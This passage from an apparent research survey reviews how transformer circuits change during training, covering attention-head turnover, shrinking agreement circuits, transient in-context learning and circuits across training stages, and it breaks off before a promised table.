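Tigges and colleagues followed individual heads through the training of Pythia 160M. Head 4.6 (layer 4, head 6, counting from zero) began to act as a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion, a tenth of the way through the run. Other heads took its place, and the model kept solving the indirect object task. Head 5.9, the main successor head, lost that function towards the end of training, just as head 11.0 was gaining it. Earlier studies found that components stayed the same once formed, but they covered at most 50 million tokens of training, far too few to reach either change.

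The algorithm changed much less than the heads that carried it out. At each checkpoint, Tigges and colleagues identified the relevant heads again, requiring each one to score above 10% on a test of its function and to lower the logit difference when patched. They then recalculated what share of the effect of each step in the algorithm came from the expected kinds of head. Any head that passes the tests counts towards this share, so the share stays level when one name mover replaces another.

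In all five models they tested, the shares stayed roughly level once the circuit had formed and did not shift suddenly when heads changed function. They measured every checkpoint after that point in Pythia 160M and about a third of them in the larger models. The test would miss a switch between induction heads and duplicate-token heads, because both count towards the step that detects the repeated name.

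Tigges and colleagues also compared each checkpoint's circuit with those at all earlier checkpoints, using a smoothed Jaccard overlap. Larger models had higher overlaps and fewer sharp drops, while Pythia 70M and 160M fluctuated most. The circuit for gendered pronouns sometimes changed considerably even late in training. Overlap with the final circuit fluctuated between checkpoints but tended to rise.

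Larger models have larger circuits, so replacing one component changes the overlap less, which may partly explain why their circuits appear steadier. Replacing one component in a circuit of 10 gives an overlap of 9/11, or 0.82, while replacing one in a circuit of 50 gives 49/51, or 0.96. Tigges and colleagues do not report how much the overlap varies across repeated searches at one checkpoint, so some of the fluctuation in the small models could be noise.

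### Induction heads that leave the circuit

In Xu's three models, the first induction circuit and the final one have an overlap of only 0.29 to 0.33. The first circuit here means all heads above the threshold at the earliest sampled checkpoint where any head is. The overlap stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 when Xu varied the threshold from 30 to 100 times even attention. The similar figures conceal different histories, which can be worked out from the overlaps and the sizes of the circuits:

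| Model | Heads at first | Lost | Joined | Heads at the end | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| OLMo 1B | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| OLMoE | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2/7 = 0.29 |

OLMo's circuit gained heads without losing any, so its low overlap is not evidence that heads were replaced. In the other two models, most of the original heads dropped out of the circuit, including some of the strongest. At OLMoE's first checkpoint, its top two heads gave the induction target 165 and 156 times as much attention as an even spread would. By the end, those figures had fallen to 3 and 1. In Pythia 1B, one head declined from 164 times to about the threshold of 50.

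A head that no longer attends like an induction head may still help the model do induction. Xu tested this by setting the output of such heads to zero and measuring how often the model still completed a repeated pair among random tokens. In Pythia, removing the three heads that later stopped attending this way cut accuracy by 10.2 percentage points at the first checkpoint but made no real difference at the end of training. In OLMoE, removing the three such heads cut accuracy by 10.3 points at the first checkpoint and still cut it by 4.0 points at the end.

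The difference depends on what the heads became. All three of Pythia's heads became attention sinks. One of OLMoE's heads did too, but its two strongest became duplicate-token heads, like those in GPT-2 small's circuit for identifying indirect objects.

| Head or heads | Induction score, first → final | Final role | Accuracy lost by ablation at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, the three lost heads | Above 50 → about 50 or lower | Attention sinks | None |
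| OLMoE, head 10.2 | 59 → 20 | Attention sink | 0.3 points |
| OLMoE, head 6.1 | 156 → 1 | Duplicate-token head | 3.1 points |
| OLMoE, head 3.15 | Never above 1 | Duplicate-token head throughout | 3.2 points |

Head 3.15, the most informative case, never attended like an induction head, so a search based only on induction scores would have missed it. Yet removing it did much more damage than the roughly 0.5 points lost by removing random heads from the same layer. Heads 6.1 and 3.15 evidently contribute to induction by detecting that a token has occurred before, so head 6.1 changed its role within the circuit, while head 10.2 and the Pythia heads dropped out of it.

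Xu describes duplicate detection as a step of the standard induction circuit, but the textbook version uses a previous-token head and needs no duplicate-token head. A later head could use a duplicate-token head's output to find where the token last occurred, then attend to the position after it. The ablations show that OLMoE depends on its duplicate-token heads, but not whether it uses them this way.

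These effects are also hard to compare over time, because accuracy on the random sequences fell during training. It must have been at least 10% at the first checkpoint, where ablation lowered it by 10 points, but it was only about 4–5% at the end. A 4-point drop near the end is therefore almost all the accuracy the model had left. Induction on ordinary text may not have weakened in the same way. Xu compared each result with ablations of four to eight random sets of heads, so the main effects are unlikely to be chance, but the results cover only one training run per model. Only OLMoE had heads that moved to duplicate detection.

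Unlike induction heads, attention sinks never lost their role once they formed. Their number grew from 7 to 63 in Pythia, from 11 to 202 in OLMo and from 4 to 176 in OLMoE. Turnover therefore doesn't affect every attention pattern equally.

Induction heads do not always change. In a separate study, Xu trained a model with 124 million weights on one collection of web text for 17,600 updates and then on a similar one for another 8,000. The five induction heads present when the text changed kept their function throughout the second stage of training.

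### The shrinking circuit for subject–verb agreement

A single run can't show whether turnover is typical. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied Pythia 1B and all ten seeds of Pythia 410M. The models had to prefer "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", and a pair counted as correct only if both choices were right. At update 512, every model got less than 2% of the pairs right. The median accuracy of the ten seeds had reached 96.9% by update 2,000 and was 91.7% at the end of training. Pythia 1B went from 99.0% to 94.8% over the same period. Behaviour was therefore fairly stable from update 2,000, apart from a small decline that Yao and colleagues could not fully explain.

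They measured a component's importance by its effect on the agreement gap, which is the logarithm of how many times more probable the right verb is than the wrong one. Necessity is the share of the gap that disappears when they replace the component's activation with its average. Sufficiency is how far the gap moves towards its value for the other sentence when they patch in the component's activation from that sentence:

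necessity = (original gap − gap after averaging) / original gap

sufficiency = (original gap − gap after patching) / (original gap − gap for the other sentence)

At each checkpoint, they used relevance patching to rank the MLP neurons at the subject's position. They then estimated how many of the top neurons they needed to reach 50% on both measures. The table gives this number for Pythia 1B, along with the lower of the two measures for each of the model's three main heads.

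| Update | Neurons needed | Head 15.7 | Head 15.2 | Head 13.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49.4% | 30.7% | At most 3.5% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

The set of neurons mostly shrank, while one head replaced another. Of the 83 neurons needed at update 5,000, 70 had been among the original 555, and all 21 needed at update 18,000 had been among the 42 needed at update 8,000. The Jaccard overlap between the sets at updates 2,000 and 5,000 is only 0.12 because the earlier set was so much larger. Head 13.7 had almost no effect at update 2,000 but gradually became the main carrier of the subject's number, while the effect of head 15.7 faded.

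The same neurons could serve both heads because any later head can read what a neuron adds to the residual stream. Yao and colleagues tested which head each neuron acted through by patching the neuron while blocking its effect through one head. Early on, most of the important neurons acted through head 15.7. Around the middle of the transition, many acted through both heads, and by the end most acted through head 13.7. The neurons kept their function, but a different head passed on their information.

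The pattern recurred across the seeds of Pythia 410M, with exceptions. In the eight runs without training spikes, the median number of neurons needed fell from about 470 at update 2,000 to 14 at the end. In two of these runs, the number rose again after reaching a low point, from 24 to 58 in one and from 23 to 48 in the other. Yao and colleagues estimated the numbers by interpolating between powers of two, so changes of a few neurons mean little, but the fall from 470 to 14 is far larger than the interpolation error.

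The set of the three most important heads changed in all ten seeds. The single most important head changed in six, but two of those were the runs with spikes in their prediction error. Among the other eight runs, it changed in four. The new top head was in an earlier layer in three of those four runs and in a later layer in the other, so the changes had no consistent direction.

In one of the two runs with spikes, the spike around update 83,000 left agreement largely intact but increased the number of neurons the circuit needed. That number then fell again, to 30, and these 30 neurons included none of the 12 that the circuit had needed at update 50,000. In the other run, the model lost much of its ability to choose the right verb around update 123,000, then relearned it and finished with a circuit of 255 neurons. A model can evidently rebuild a circuit from different neurons, and the new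 circuit starts out large.

Yao and colleagues then built a smaller circuit by hand for the finished Pythia 1B. It has ten neurons at the subject, head 13.7, and eight neurons at the position where the verb comes next. The original gap was 3.48, which made the right verb about 32 times as probable as the wrong one. Averaging the circuit's activations reduced the gap to 0.76, for a necessity of 78%. Patching in the activations from the other sentence changed it to −2.29, for a sufficiency of 83%. Intervening on all the MLP neurons at these positions in the relevant layers, about 6,000 times as many, gave only slightly higher figures, with a necessity of 83% and a sufficiency of 88%.

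The circuit also worked on other sentence types and on 80 sentences from Wikipedia, where its necessity was 73% and its sufficiency 82%. It failed when an adverb came just before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". Head 15.2 and some neurons at the preposition also carry information about number, so the 19 parts are the main route but not the whole mechanism. Choosing these parts took manual judgement, and we have no equally compact hand-built circuit from update 2,000 for comparison. The evidence that the circuit shrank therefore comes from the automatic counts in the table, which were made with the same procedure at every checkpoint.

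The shrinkage does not seem to come from the ranking method either. At update 2,000, the top 16 neurons in Pythia 1B accounted for only 12% of the gain in necessity and 18% of the gain in sufficiency from adding 1,024 neurons to the heads. At the end of training, the top 16 accounted for 52% and 65%. A different version of the score gave similar results.

### Changing heads for factual recall

Unlike grammar, which needs one rule, factual recall needs many separate associations. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) studied how OLMo 7B recalls 160 facts, such as the capital of Canada or the director of *The Godfather*. They examined 40 checkpoints between 20 and 838 billion tokens, plus the final model at 2.7 trillion. At each one, they traced contributions backward from the predicted token and kept those above a threshold. This method involves no ablation,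 so it shows which heads contributed to a prediction but not what the model would have done without them.

They sorted the heads by how widely they contributed. General heads are active across whole sentences, relation heads on the answers to one type of question, and answer-specific heads only on particular answers. A small fourth group is active on both subjects and answers. The number of active heads rose from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. General heads increased from 94 to 233, relation heads from 8 to 78, and answer-specific heads from 11 to 99.

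General heads were also the most stable. From one checkpoint to the next, usually 21 billion tokens later, a general head had a 95% chance of remaining general, and a relation head had a 72% chance of keeping its role. An answer-specific head had a 48% chance of keeping its role, a 29% chance of becoming inactive, and a 21% chance of becoming a relation head.

This is less turnover than it first appears. A head counts as answer-specific only if it doesn't qualify for a broader role, so one that starts contributing to more answers leaves the category even if it still contributes to the original ones. The category is also sensitive to noise, because a head usually qualifies if it is active on one token of a single answer. Hakimi and colleagues emphasise that the answer-specific heads in the final model have an overlap of just 0.2 with those at the previous checkpoint, but the model trained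 on 1.9 trillion tokens between the two, more than twice as many as it had trained on before then.

The model's behaviour was not stable throughout the study, because it was still learning some facts. It reached 80% accuracy on questions about places at 104 billion tokens, but on questions about people's names only at 293 billion. Changes after 293 billion tokens are therefore better evidence that a circuit's parts can change while the behaviour stays steady. The questions about names also involved more changes of role than those about places.

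MLP blocks looked much steadier than heads. All 32 remained active, and most stayed general. Hakimi and colleagues warn that this may be because they used a higher threshold for MLP blocks and treated thousands of neurons as one unit. The agreement circuit supports the warning. The number of neurons most important to it fell from hundreds to dozens, and a list of whole MLP blocks could easily miss that change.

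The agreement circuit shrank while the number of heads active in factual recall nearly quadrupled. These results are compatible because Yao and colleagues looked for the fewest neurons that control one grammatical choice, while Hakimi and colleagues counted every head that contributed noticeably to any of 160 facts. A model could use fewer parts for each prediction and more parts overall if it used different parts for different facts. Li and Subramani found that OLMo 2 1B reused components across prompts most in the first 32 billion tokens of training, and that most of the later decline came between 76 and 399 billion. This is consistent with the model using more specialized parts, but its accuracy on several of their tasks was near chance for much of that time.

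### Possible causes of turnover

Backup heads, like the backup name movers in GPT-2 small, are one candidate. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that a search of that model can easily miss them. Ranking heads by the damage from ablating each one alone placed a known backup above a randomly chosen other head only 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Removing three main name movers first raised the figure to 94%.

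If similar heads exist during training, the model could lose a name mover without losing the behaviour. Tigges and colleagues consider this plausible but did not test it, and evidence from a finished model can't establish it. Researchers could test it directly by ablating head 4.6 in a checkpoint of Pythia 160M from shortly before 30 billion tokens and checking whether the heads that later replaced it took over immediately. If they did, they were already backups at that point. If the behaviour collapsed, they must have developed that function afterwards.

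Redundancy could have the same effect without any dedicated backups. When several heads do the same work, training can shift it from one to another with little effect on the loss. Both studies of the 1-billion-weight Pythia model show signs of such sharing. Heads 15.7 and 13.7 carried the subject's number together for thousands of updates. Although only a few heads exceeded Xu's induction threshold, between 33 and 43 of Pythia 1B's 128 heads scored above the noise level from update 5,000 onwards. In OLMoE, ablating the heads that would later join the circuit already lowered performance by 1.7 percentage points at the first checkpoint. Redundancy makes a handover possible, but it doesn't explain why the work shifted from head 15.7 to head 13.7.

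A pressure towards sparse solutions could explain the direction of the change. Yao and colleagues suggest that the first circuit arises partly by chance from features that happen to be useful, then serves as a scaffold for a smaller, more specialised one. They compare this to grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later switches to a general rule. The shrinkage in all eight ordinary runs is consistent with this idea, as is the renewed shrinkage after the spike at update 83,000. But Yao and colleagues present it as a hypothesis and did not vary anything in training that might create the pressure.

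An experiment could vary weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every update. If weight decay drives the change, copies of a model trained without it should keep larger agreement circuits for longer than copies trained with it. The two groups would need similar accuracy, because a circuit for a poorly learned task may differ for other reasons.

The growth of attention sinks may also explain why induction heads drop out of the circuit, since all three that Pythia lost became sinks. A head that attends mostly to the first token has little attention left for an induction target. But it isn't clear whether those heads dropped out because they became sinks, or became sinks because other heads had already made them unnecessary. Measuring their induction and sink scores at more of Pythia's checkpoints would show which changed first, and ablating the heads at each checkpoint would show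 when they stopped mattering.

No one has tested any of these explanations by changing the proposed cause during training. The existing interventions show only which former induction heads still matter (Xu's ablations) and which head carries the information at each stage (Yao and colleagues' patching).

### A stable algorithm with changing heads

Tigges and colleagues describe circuits as consistent across training, while Xu describes the membership of the induction circuit as unstable. These conclusions are compatible because the first is about the algorithm, the sequence of steps that solves the task, and the second is about which heads carry out those steps. Tigges and colleagues found both in Pythia 160M, where name movers were replaced while the model continued to solve the task by the same three steps.

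Whether an algorithm has stayed the same also depends on how detailed the description is. Pythia 1B's method for agreement was the same in outline at update 2,000 and at the end of training, with a head near the top of the network carrying the subject's number to the position before the verb. But the two early heads read the number almost entirely from the subject, while head 13.7 increasingly read it from the preposition as well. Patching only what head 13.7 read at the preposition had a sufficiency of less than 1% at update 5,000 and 18% at the end, compared with 38% for what it read at the subject. Some of the information therefore came to pass through an extra position, which a three-step description would leave out.

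The evidence that a circuit's algorithm stays the same during training covers fewer tasks and models than the evidence that its attention heads change. Tigges and colleagues measured the algorithm's steps over training for one task in one family of models. Heads changed in three families, on tasks from copying to factual recall. A researcher who has worked out an algorithm at one checkpoint therefore has some reason to expect it at a later one, but should identify the heads again before ablating or editing them.

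## When a behaviour appears and then fades

A circuit can lose some of its heads while the model goes on doing the task. But sometimes the model stops being able to do the task, even though its training text hasn't changed and its loss is still falling. Researchers call this transience.

In *What a Small Autoregressive Transformer Briefly Learns and Then Forgets*, Li and Sreedhar trained a model with 11.5 million weights on text resembling TinyStories, using five seeds. On three of eight tests of sentence structure, accuracy peaked between updates 180 and 2,130 and then fell in every seed. On most tests of word association, the model seemed to learn the association and keep it.

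| Test | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ending a sentence | 74% | 24% |
| Continuing after a modal verb | 87% | 66% |
| Putting adjectives in order | 89% | 64% |

Li and Sreedhar trained two more seeds and patched activations between the peak and final checkpoints of each run to find where the model lost its ability to end sentences. The first three layers had the largest effect, 38 percentage points in one seed and 23 in the other, although the second result falls just short of the usual significance level. Ablation then identified one critical head in each seed. Both heads are in the first layer, so they could be counterparts even though their numbers differ. Some heads had opposite effects on different tests in the finished model, which suggests that training had repurposed them rather than simply damaged them.

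Li and Sreedhar offer this as a source of hypotheses from one small model size and make no claim about larger models.

### From the prompt to memorised answers

Most research on transience concerns in-context learning, in which a model uses examples in its prompt to do a task without any change to its weights. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained 12-layer models on images of handwritten characters. Each prompt contained eight labelled images and a ninth for the model to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the model could copy their label. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise it instead.

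Two tests distinguish these strategies. In one, the researchers relabelled the characters in each prompt as 0 or 1 at random, so that only the prompt gave the answer. In the other, the prompt had no example of the character in question, so only memory could help. Accuracy on the first test rose and then fell, while accuracy on the second rose slowly and the training loss kept falling. The models stopped copying from the prompt even though copying would have been enough to answer every training question. An earlier study with the same set-up missed the decline because it stopped at 500,000 updates, before the peak, whereas Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million.

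In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) traced the change in a model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP blocks, using prompts with only two labelled images. The final strategy was a hybrid. The model had memorised which label belonged to each character, but it could use this knowledge only when the label appeared somewhere in the prompt, even next to the wrong image. When the researchers swapped the two labels in a prompt, the model followed the swapped labels early in training and the memorised ones later.

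Both strategies use the same second-layer heads, which attend to a label and copy it to the output. The first layer determines which label they attend to. Early in training, first-layer heads attend to the previous token, forming an induction circuit. Later they attend to the current position, and the second layer matches the new image to its memorised label instead. The researchers put the finished model's second layer into earlier checkpoints and found that the swap made little difference to behaviour in checkpoints saved after the circuit first formed. The second-layer heads therefore stay the same while the behaviour changes, which is the reverse of turnover.

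The shared layer helps explain why the temporary strategy appears. When the researchers trained a model on data that it could solve only from the prompt, learning stalled for a long time. When they gave it the second layer of the finished model, it learned quickly. Learning the memory strategy therefore helps build a part that the prompt strategy can use before the memory strategy does.

Singh and colleagues capture this in a small mathematical model:

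loss = (error of prompt strategy + μ) × (error of memory strategy) + α × |**a**|² × |**d**|²

The vectors **a** and **d** represent the first-layer parts of the prompt and memory strategies. Both errors also depend on two shared vectors, which represent the second layer. The last term penalises having **a** and **d** at the same time. The prompt strategy develops faster because **a** has 20 entries and **d** has 160. If μ is above zero, only the memory strategy can bring the loss to zero, so **d** eventually grows and **a** shrinks back to zero. If μ is zero, the prompt strategy remains.

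The prompt strategy has to match two different drawings of the same character, which may put it at a slight disadvantage. The researchers tested this by including an exact copy of the new image in the prompt. In-context learning then persisted in the two-layer model and showed no sign of fading in the larger models from the 2023 experiments.

Whether the two strategies generally share parts is less certain. Nguyen and Reddy (2024) studied another small transformer and concluded that the circuits for memorising and generalising are largely independent. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, used sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before it, according to one of a fixed number of rules. With an intermediate number of rules, an induction circuit formed and then gave way to one that recognised which training rule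 had produced the sequence. Here the first layer attended to the previous symbol under both strategies and the second layer changed, so which parts survive the switch depends on the task.

### The trade-off between loss and complexity

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) explains transience without reference to particular heads. The prompts contain pairs of inputs and outputs. Each input is a list of eight numbers, and each output is a weighted sum of those numbers plus noise. The model has to predict the output for a new input. Each set of eight weights is one task, and training draws tasks from a fixed list.

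A model can estimate the weights from the prompt by ridge regression, a standard statistical method that works for any task. It can also compare the prompt with the tasks it has memorised, which is more accurate on the training tasks but less accurate on new ones. The number of training tasks determined which method the model used.

| Training tasks | Course of training |
|---|---|
| Very few | Straight to memorising |
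| 16–128 | Towards ridge regression, then to memorising |
| 182–256 | Ends between the two |
| 362 or more | Ridge regression, which lasts to the end |

The explanation borrows a formula from Bayesian statistics. After *n* training samples, the preferred solution is the one with the lowest cost:

cost ≈ *n* × loss + λ × log *n*

Here λ is the local learning coefficient, the measure of complexity that Hoogland and colleagues used to divide training into stages. Suppose that memorising has a loss 0.01 lower than ridge regression but a λ 20 higher. After 1,000 samples, memorising has an advantage of 10 from its lower loss and a penalty of 138 from its extra complexity, so ridge regression is better. After 100,000 samples, the advantage is 1,000 and the penalty is only 230, so memorising is better. The switch happens at about 20,000 samples. Adding tasks narrows the gap in loss and makes memorising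 more complex, so the switch comes later.

Measurements partly support this account. The λ of models that ended up memorising rose with the number of tasks, and passed the value for ridge regression at around the number where transience began. Unexpectedly, this λ stopped rising above 32 tasks. The formula also describes Bayesian inference, not the gradual updates of ordinary training, and it implies that the general solution should always fade eventually. With 362 or more tasks it never did, and Carroll and colleagues leave the reason open.

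Limited capacity is one possible reason. In Gibson and colleagues' experiments, the general solution lasted longer as the number of rules approached a limit, roughly in proportion to 1/(limit − number of rules)². Above the limit, the network apparently could not reliably store and retrieve any of the rules, so it could not switch to using them.

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) argues that the general solution is approximately the memorising solution without its finer terms. If so, a model learning to memorise would pass close to the general solution without any competition between circuits. The paper calls transience underfitting, whereas Gibson and colleagues call it a form of overfitting. Both can be right, since the early model underfits the training tasks and the later one fits them too closely to handle new ones. The accounts differ more over mechanism,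 because Gibson and colleagues traced separate circuits for the two solutions.

### Unfamiliar words in language models

All these models learned artificial tasks. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) found a related loss in models trained on ordinary text. They studied structural in-context learning, the ability to work out a word's role from the sentence alone. An English speaker can tell that "gluck" is a noun in "The gluck is wug" without having seen either word. They tested for this ability in models by replacing a word's embedding with a random vector, which removes everything the model has memorised about the word.

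They first used three seeds of MultiBERTs, a set of models that fill in missing words. At each checkpoint, they trained a simple classifier to tell nouns from adjectives using the model's activations, then applied it to sentences in which random vectors replaced the noun and the adjective. Accuracy on these sentences rose sharply early in training and later fell to chance.

Pythia 1.4B showed the same pattern on syllogisms of the form "All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are", where the answer is Z. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% with ordinary letters, but when X was an unseen token, it rose and then dropped below chance. The model had lost the ability to solve the syllogism for arbitrary symbols.

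### Which conditions favour fading

Long training gives a slower strategy time to take over, and repeating the same items makes them easier to memorise. In the 2023 experiments, Singh and colleagues compared two datasets with 256,000 image–label pairs each. One had 12,800 characters with 20 images each, and the other had 1,600 characters with 160 images each. In-context learning reached a higher peak and faded more slowly on the dataset with more characters, perhaps because each character appeared less often. Wider models also lost it more slowly, but deeper ones did not.

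A small vocabulary might have a similar effect to a small set of characters. In an artificial grammar task, Anand and colleagues saw structural in-context learning fade with vocabularies of 1,000, 10,000 and 20,000 words. The smallest vocabulary generally encouraged memorising, but a small vocabulary helped when word frequencies were very uneven, probably because even the rare words then appeared often enough to learn.

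The effect of uneven frequencies depends on how uneven they are. Singh and colleagues made the frequency of the *r*th most common character proportional to 1/*r*^α. With α = 1, close to the pattern of words in natural language, in-context learning peaked much later and faded slowly. With α = 2, it never appeared, because the model could memorise the few characters that made up most of the data.

One grammatical rule survived in models trained on stories but faded in models trained on web text. The results above suggest the opposite should happen, because stories have a small vocabulary and developers often repeat them during training. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, trained four-layer models with 11.5 million weights on either TinyStories or filtered web text. They tested whether the models preferred "she" to "he" after prompts such as "Sue cried because". In one web run,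 accuracy reached 94% by update 925 but was close to zero by update 3,500. The rule survived in all nine runs on stories and in none of the nine on web text.

The rule survived on stories even in the runs with the least text, which repeated some 17 million tokens about 17 times to reach the roughly 288 million tokens processed in every run. Repetition therefore did not determine whether the rule survived. The optimizer settings differed between the two texts, but they do not explain the loss either, because a story model trained with the web settings kept the rule.

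Li and Sreedhar attribute the difference to how often the text supports the rule. They tested this by changing "she" to "he" after girls' names in TinyStories. When they changed every case, all three seeds lost the rule. When they changed 44%, which left the evidence about evenly balanced, none lost it outright. A similar experiment replaced "an" with "a" before vowels:

| Share of "an" replaced | Final accuracy |
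|---|---|
| 0% | 96% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 67% | 49% |
| 75% | 29% |
| 90% | 13% |
| 100% | 0% |

These edits left everything else in the stories unchanged, so they are strong evidence that contrary examples can destroy a rule. The evidence that support alone decides whether a rule survives is weaker. Li and Sreedhar added sentences supporting the pronoun rule to the web text, at up to three times the rate in TinyStories, and no run recovered it. In one run that received all the extra sentences early, accuracy reached 100% but fell again once they stopped. The added sentences used different names from the test, so the model had to generalise across names. The main counting method also missed girls' names in the web text because the tokenizer had split them. Li and Sreedhar have therefore not established how much support a rule needs.

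The circuits differed too. When the preference for "she" peaked in the story models, a single head in the last layer accounted for 75–90% of it, and ablating that head removed almost all of it. The head varied between seeds. The web models had no dominant head by the end of training. Patching the output of one late MLP block from a finished web model into its peak checkpoint reproduced at least half of the collapse. When components were patched from the peak checkpoint into the finished model, no single component restored more than 38% of the lost preference.

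### Large models trained on mostly new text

Large models usually see most of their training text only once, which should make specific answers harder to memorise. Tigges and colleagues saw little unlearning on their four tasks in Pythia. But Li and Sreedhar ran their pronoun test on public checkpoints and found that the rule emerged early in every Pythia model from 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, then collapsed in those with fewer than 410 million. The smallest model had the deepest loss.

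The results are compatible, even though one of Tigges and colleagues' tasks also concerns gendered pronouns. They measured logit differences, which can stay positive on average while one kind of answer is always wrong. Suppose a model's logit for "he" is 5 higher than its logit for "she" after "Paul" and 1 higher after "Sue". The correct pronoun's logit is then higher by 2 on average, yet the model chooses "he" both times. Measuring accuracy separately for women's names would reveal the problem.

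Even a larger model trained on new text can lose an ability. Pythia 1.4B kept the pronoun rule but lost the ability to handle unseen tokens in syllogisms. Four common tasks are a small sample, and the training text probably supports all of them well. Abilities seem most at risk when the text rarely requires them or when a memorised answer works almost as well.

### Preventing the loss

Developers could stop training before an ability fades, but the model would miss any gains from further training. Singh and colleagues had more success with L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights. At moderate strength, it kept in-context learning from fading for as long as they trained, though the models then memorised little. Too strong a penalty brought the fading back. Applying the penalty only to the MLP blocks or the image encoder also helped, but limiting it to the attention layers did not. This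 fits their view that in-context learning fades because memorised answers compete with it.

Regularisation did not preserve structural in-context learning. Anand and colleagues instead used active forgetting, which regularly resets all the word embeddings to random values (every 1,000 updates in their main experiments). The model can't rely on what it has stored about a word, so it has to keep using the sentence. Accuracy on unseen words became almost perfect and stayed there, but the model could no longer store useful facts about words in its embeddings.

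Temporary forgetting avoids most of this drawback by stopping the resets after a set number of updates. In a small four-layer model, the researchers reset the embeddings every 1,000 updates for the first 8,000 and then trained normally. The model remained able to handle unseen tokens, and it used memorised answers for common tokens about 90% as much as a normally trained model did.

They also repaired a finished model, GPT-2 large, by fine-tuning it on Wikipedia for 2,000 updates. In each batch, they replaced about 10% of the tokens with random embeddings, then restored the original embeddings afterwards. Accuracy on syllogisms with an unseen token rose from 2% to 93%, while accuracy with familiar letters barely changed. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same text left accuracy on unseen tokens well below chance. Nobody has yet shown that forgetting works in the full training of a large language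 model.

### Lost abilities and failing tests

A model's score can fall without the model losing an ability. Suppose a test of sentence endings counts only a full stop as correct. A model that learns to continue the sentence with "and" will score lower, even if real stories often continue that way. Measuring the model's loss at the ends of sentences in new stories would show whether it had become worse at predicting them.

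Li and Sreedhar guarded against this problem in their pronoun study with a matched control. The models that failed on "Sue cried because" still chose "he" after "Tom cried because", so they could still complete the sentence but no longer followed the name. They also failed on a separate set of test sentences with different wording. In the web models, the activations just before the pronoun ended up with almost no detectable information about whether the name was a girl's or a boy's. These checks make a real loss much more likely than a faulty test.

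It is less clear whether the loss is permanent. By Li and Sreedhar's criteria, six of the nine web runs are unstable, meaning that accuracy was still changing by at least 20 percentage points near the end. The temporary dip in indirect object identification shows that a model can recover from a score well below chance, so these runs would need to continue for longer to settle the question.

Random embeddings pose a different problem, because the test becomes less fair as training goes on. At the start, every word has a random embedding, so a new random vector looks like any other word. By the end, nouns and adjectives form separate clusters, far from the random vectors. In Anand and colleagues' artificial task, structural in-context learning disappeared as this separation emerged. The circuit might still exist but no longer respond to random vectors as it does to words. Either way, the model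 fails when a prompt contains a very rare token. Researchers could check whether the circuit has survived by testing the finished model with invented vectors that have the typical size and position of trained embeddings but don't match any real word.

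## Following circuits through later stages of training

Pythia models go through one stage of training, on the Pile, while the models people use go through several, each starting from the final weights of the previous stage.

| Stage | What the model trains on |
|---|---|
| Warm-up, or pre-pretraining (mostly in research) | A small amount of text, often artificial, such as sequences of brackets |
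| Main pretraining | Up to trillions of tokens, mostly web text |
| Annealing | Selected text, at a falling learning rate |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts paired with good answers |
| Preference training, such as direct preference optimization (DPO) | Pairs of answers, one marked as better |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) | The model's own answers, with a reward for the good ones |

A head keeps its layer and number from one training stage to the next, so researchers can compare the models from two stages head by head, as they can with two checkpoints of one run. One of four things can happen to an existing circuit at each boundary between stages, and each leaves different traces in the later model.

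| Fate | What tests of the old circuit would show |
|---|---|
| Kept | It still does the task alone, about as well as before |
| Strengthened | It does the task better than before, and copying its activations into the earlier model improves that model |
| Bypassed | It still computes the old answer, but the output no longer depends on it. Removing a few other parts brings the old behaviour back |
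| Replaced | Ablating it does little harm, because other parts now do the task |

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced cross-model activation patching, the copying test in the second row. It copies an activation from one model to another on the same prompt, whereas ordinary patching copies between two prompts in one model. The test works only if both models use the same internal coordinates. That is plausible for two stages of one training run but not for two seeds, whose coordinates McCann found to differ by a rotation. *TuCo* (2025) uses a simpler method, which subtracts the pretrained layer's output from the fine-tuned layer's output on the same input. The difference measures how much fine-tuning adds to a response, but not which circuit it changed.

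### Induction circuits after a warm-up

Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, trained 12-layer models with 127 million weights on a warm-up text, then on English web text. They discarded the tokenizer, the embeddings and the output layer between the two stages, so the model kept nothing tied to particular words. The warm-up texts were English, German, Turkish, English with every word replaced by its part of speech, and Shuffle-Dyck, an artificial language in which every opening bracket needs a closing one but brackets of different types may cross.

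After 10 million words of the second stage, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was 45% lower with the best English warm-up than with random starting weights. It was 37% lower with the best Turkish warm-up, 35% lower with the best German one, 20% lower with parts of speech and 11% lower with Shuffle-Dyck. The models warmed up on English or on parts of speech had formed induction heads, but the Shuffle-Dyck models had not.

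To find out whether the induction circuit caused the advantage, Fittschen and colleagues copied parts of the English warm-up model into a model with random weights. They also replaced the same parts of the warm-up model with random weights. The table gives the share of the warm-up's benefit that each model had after 30 million words.

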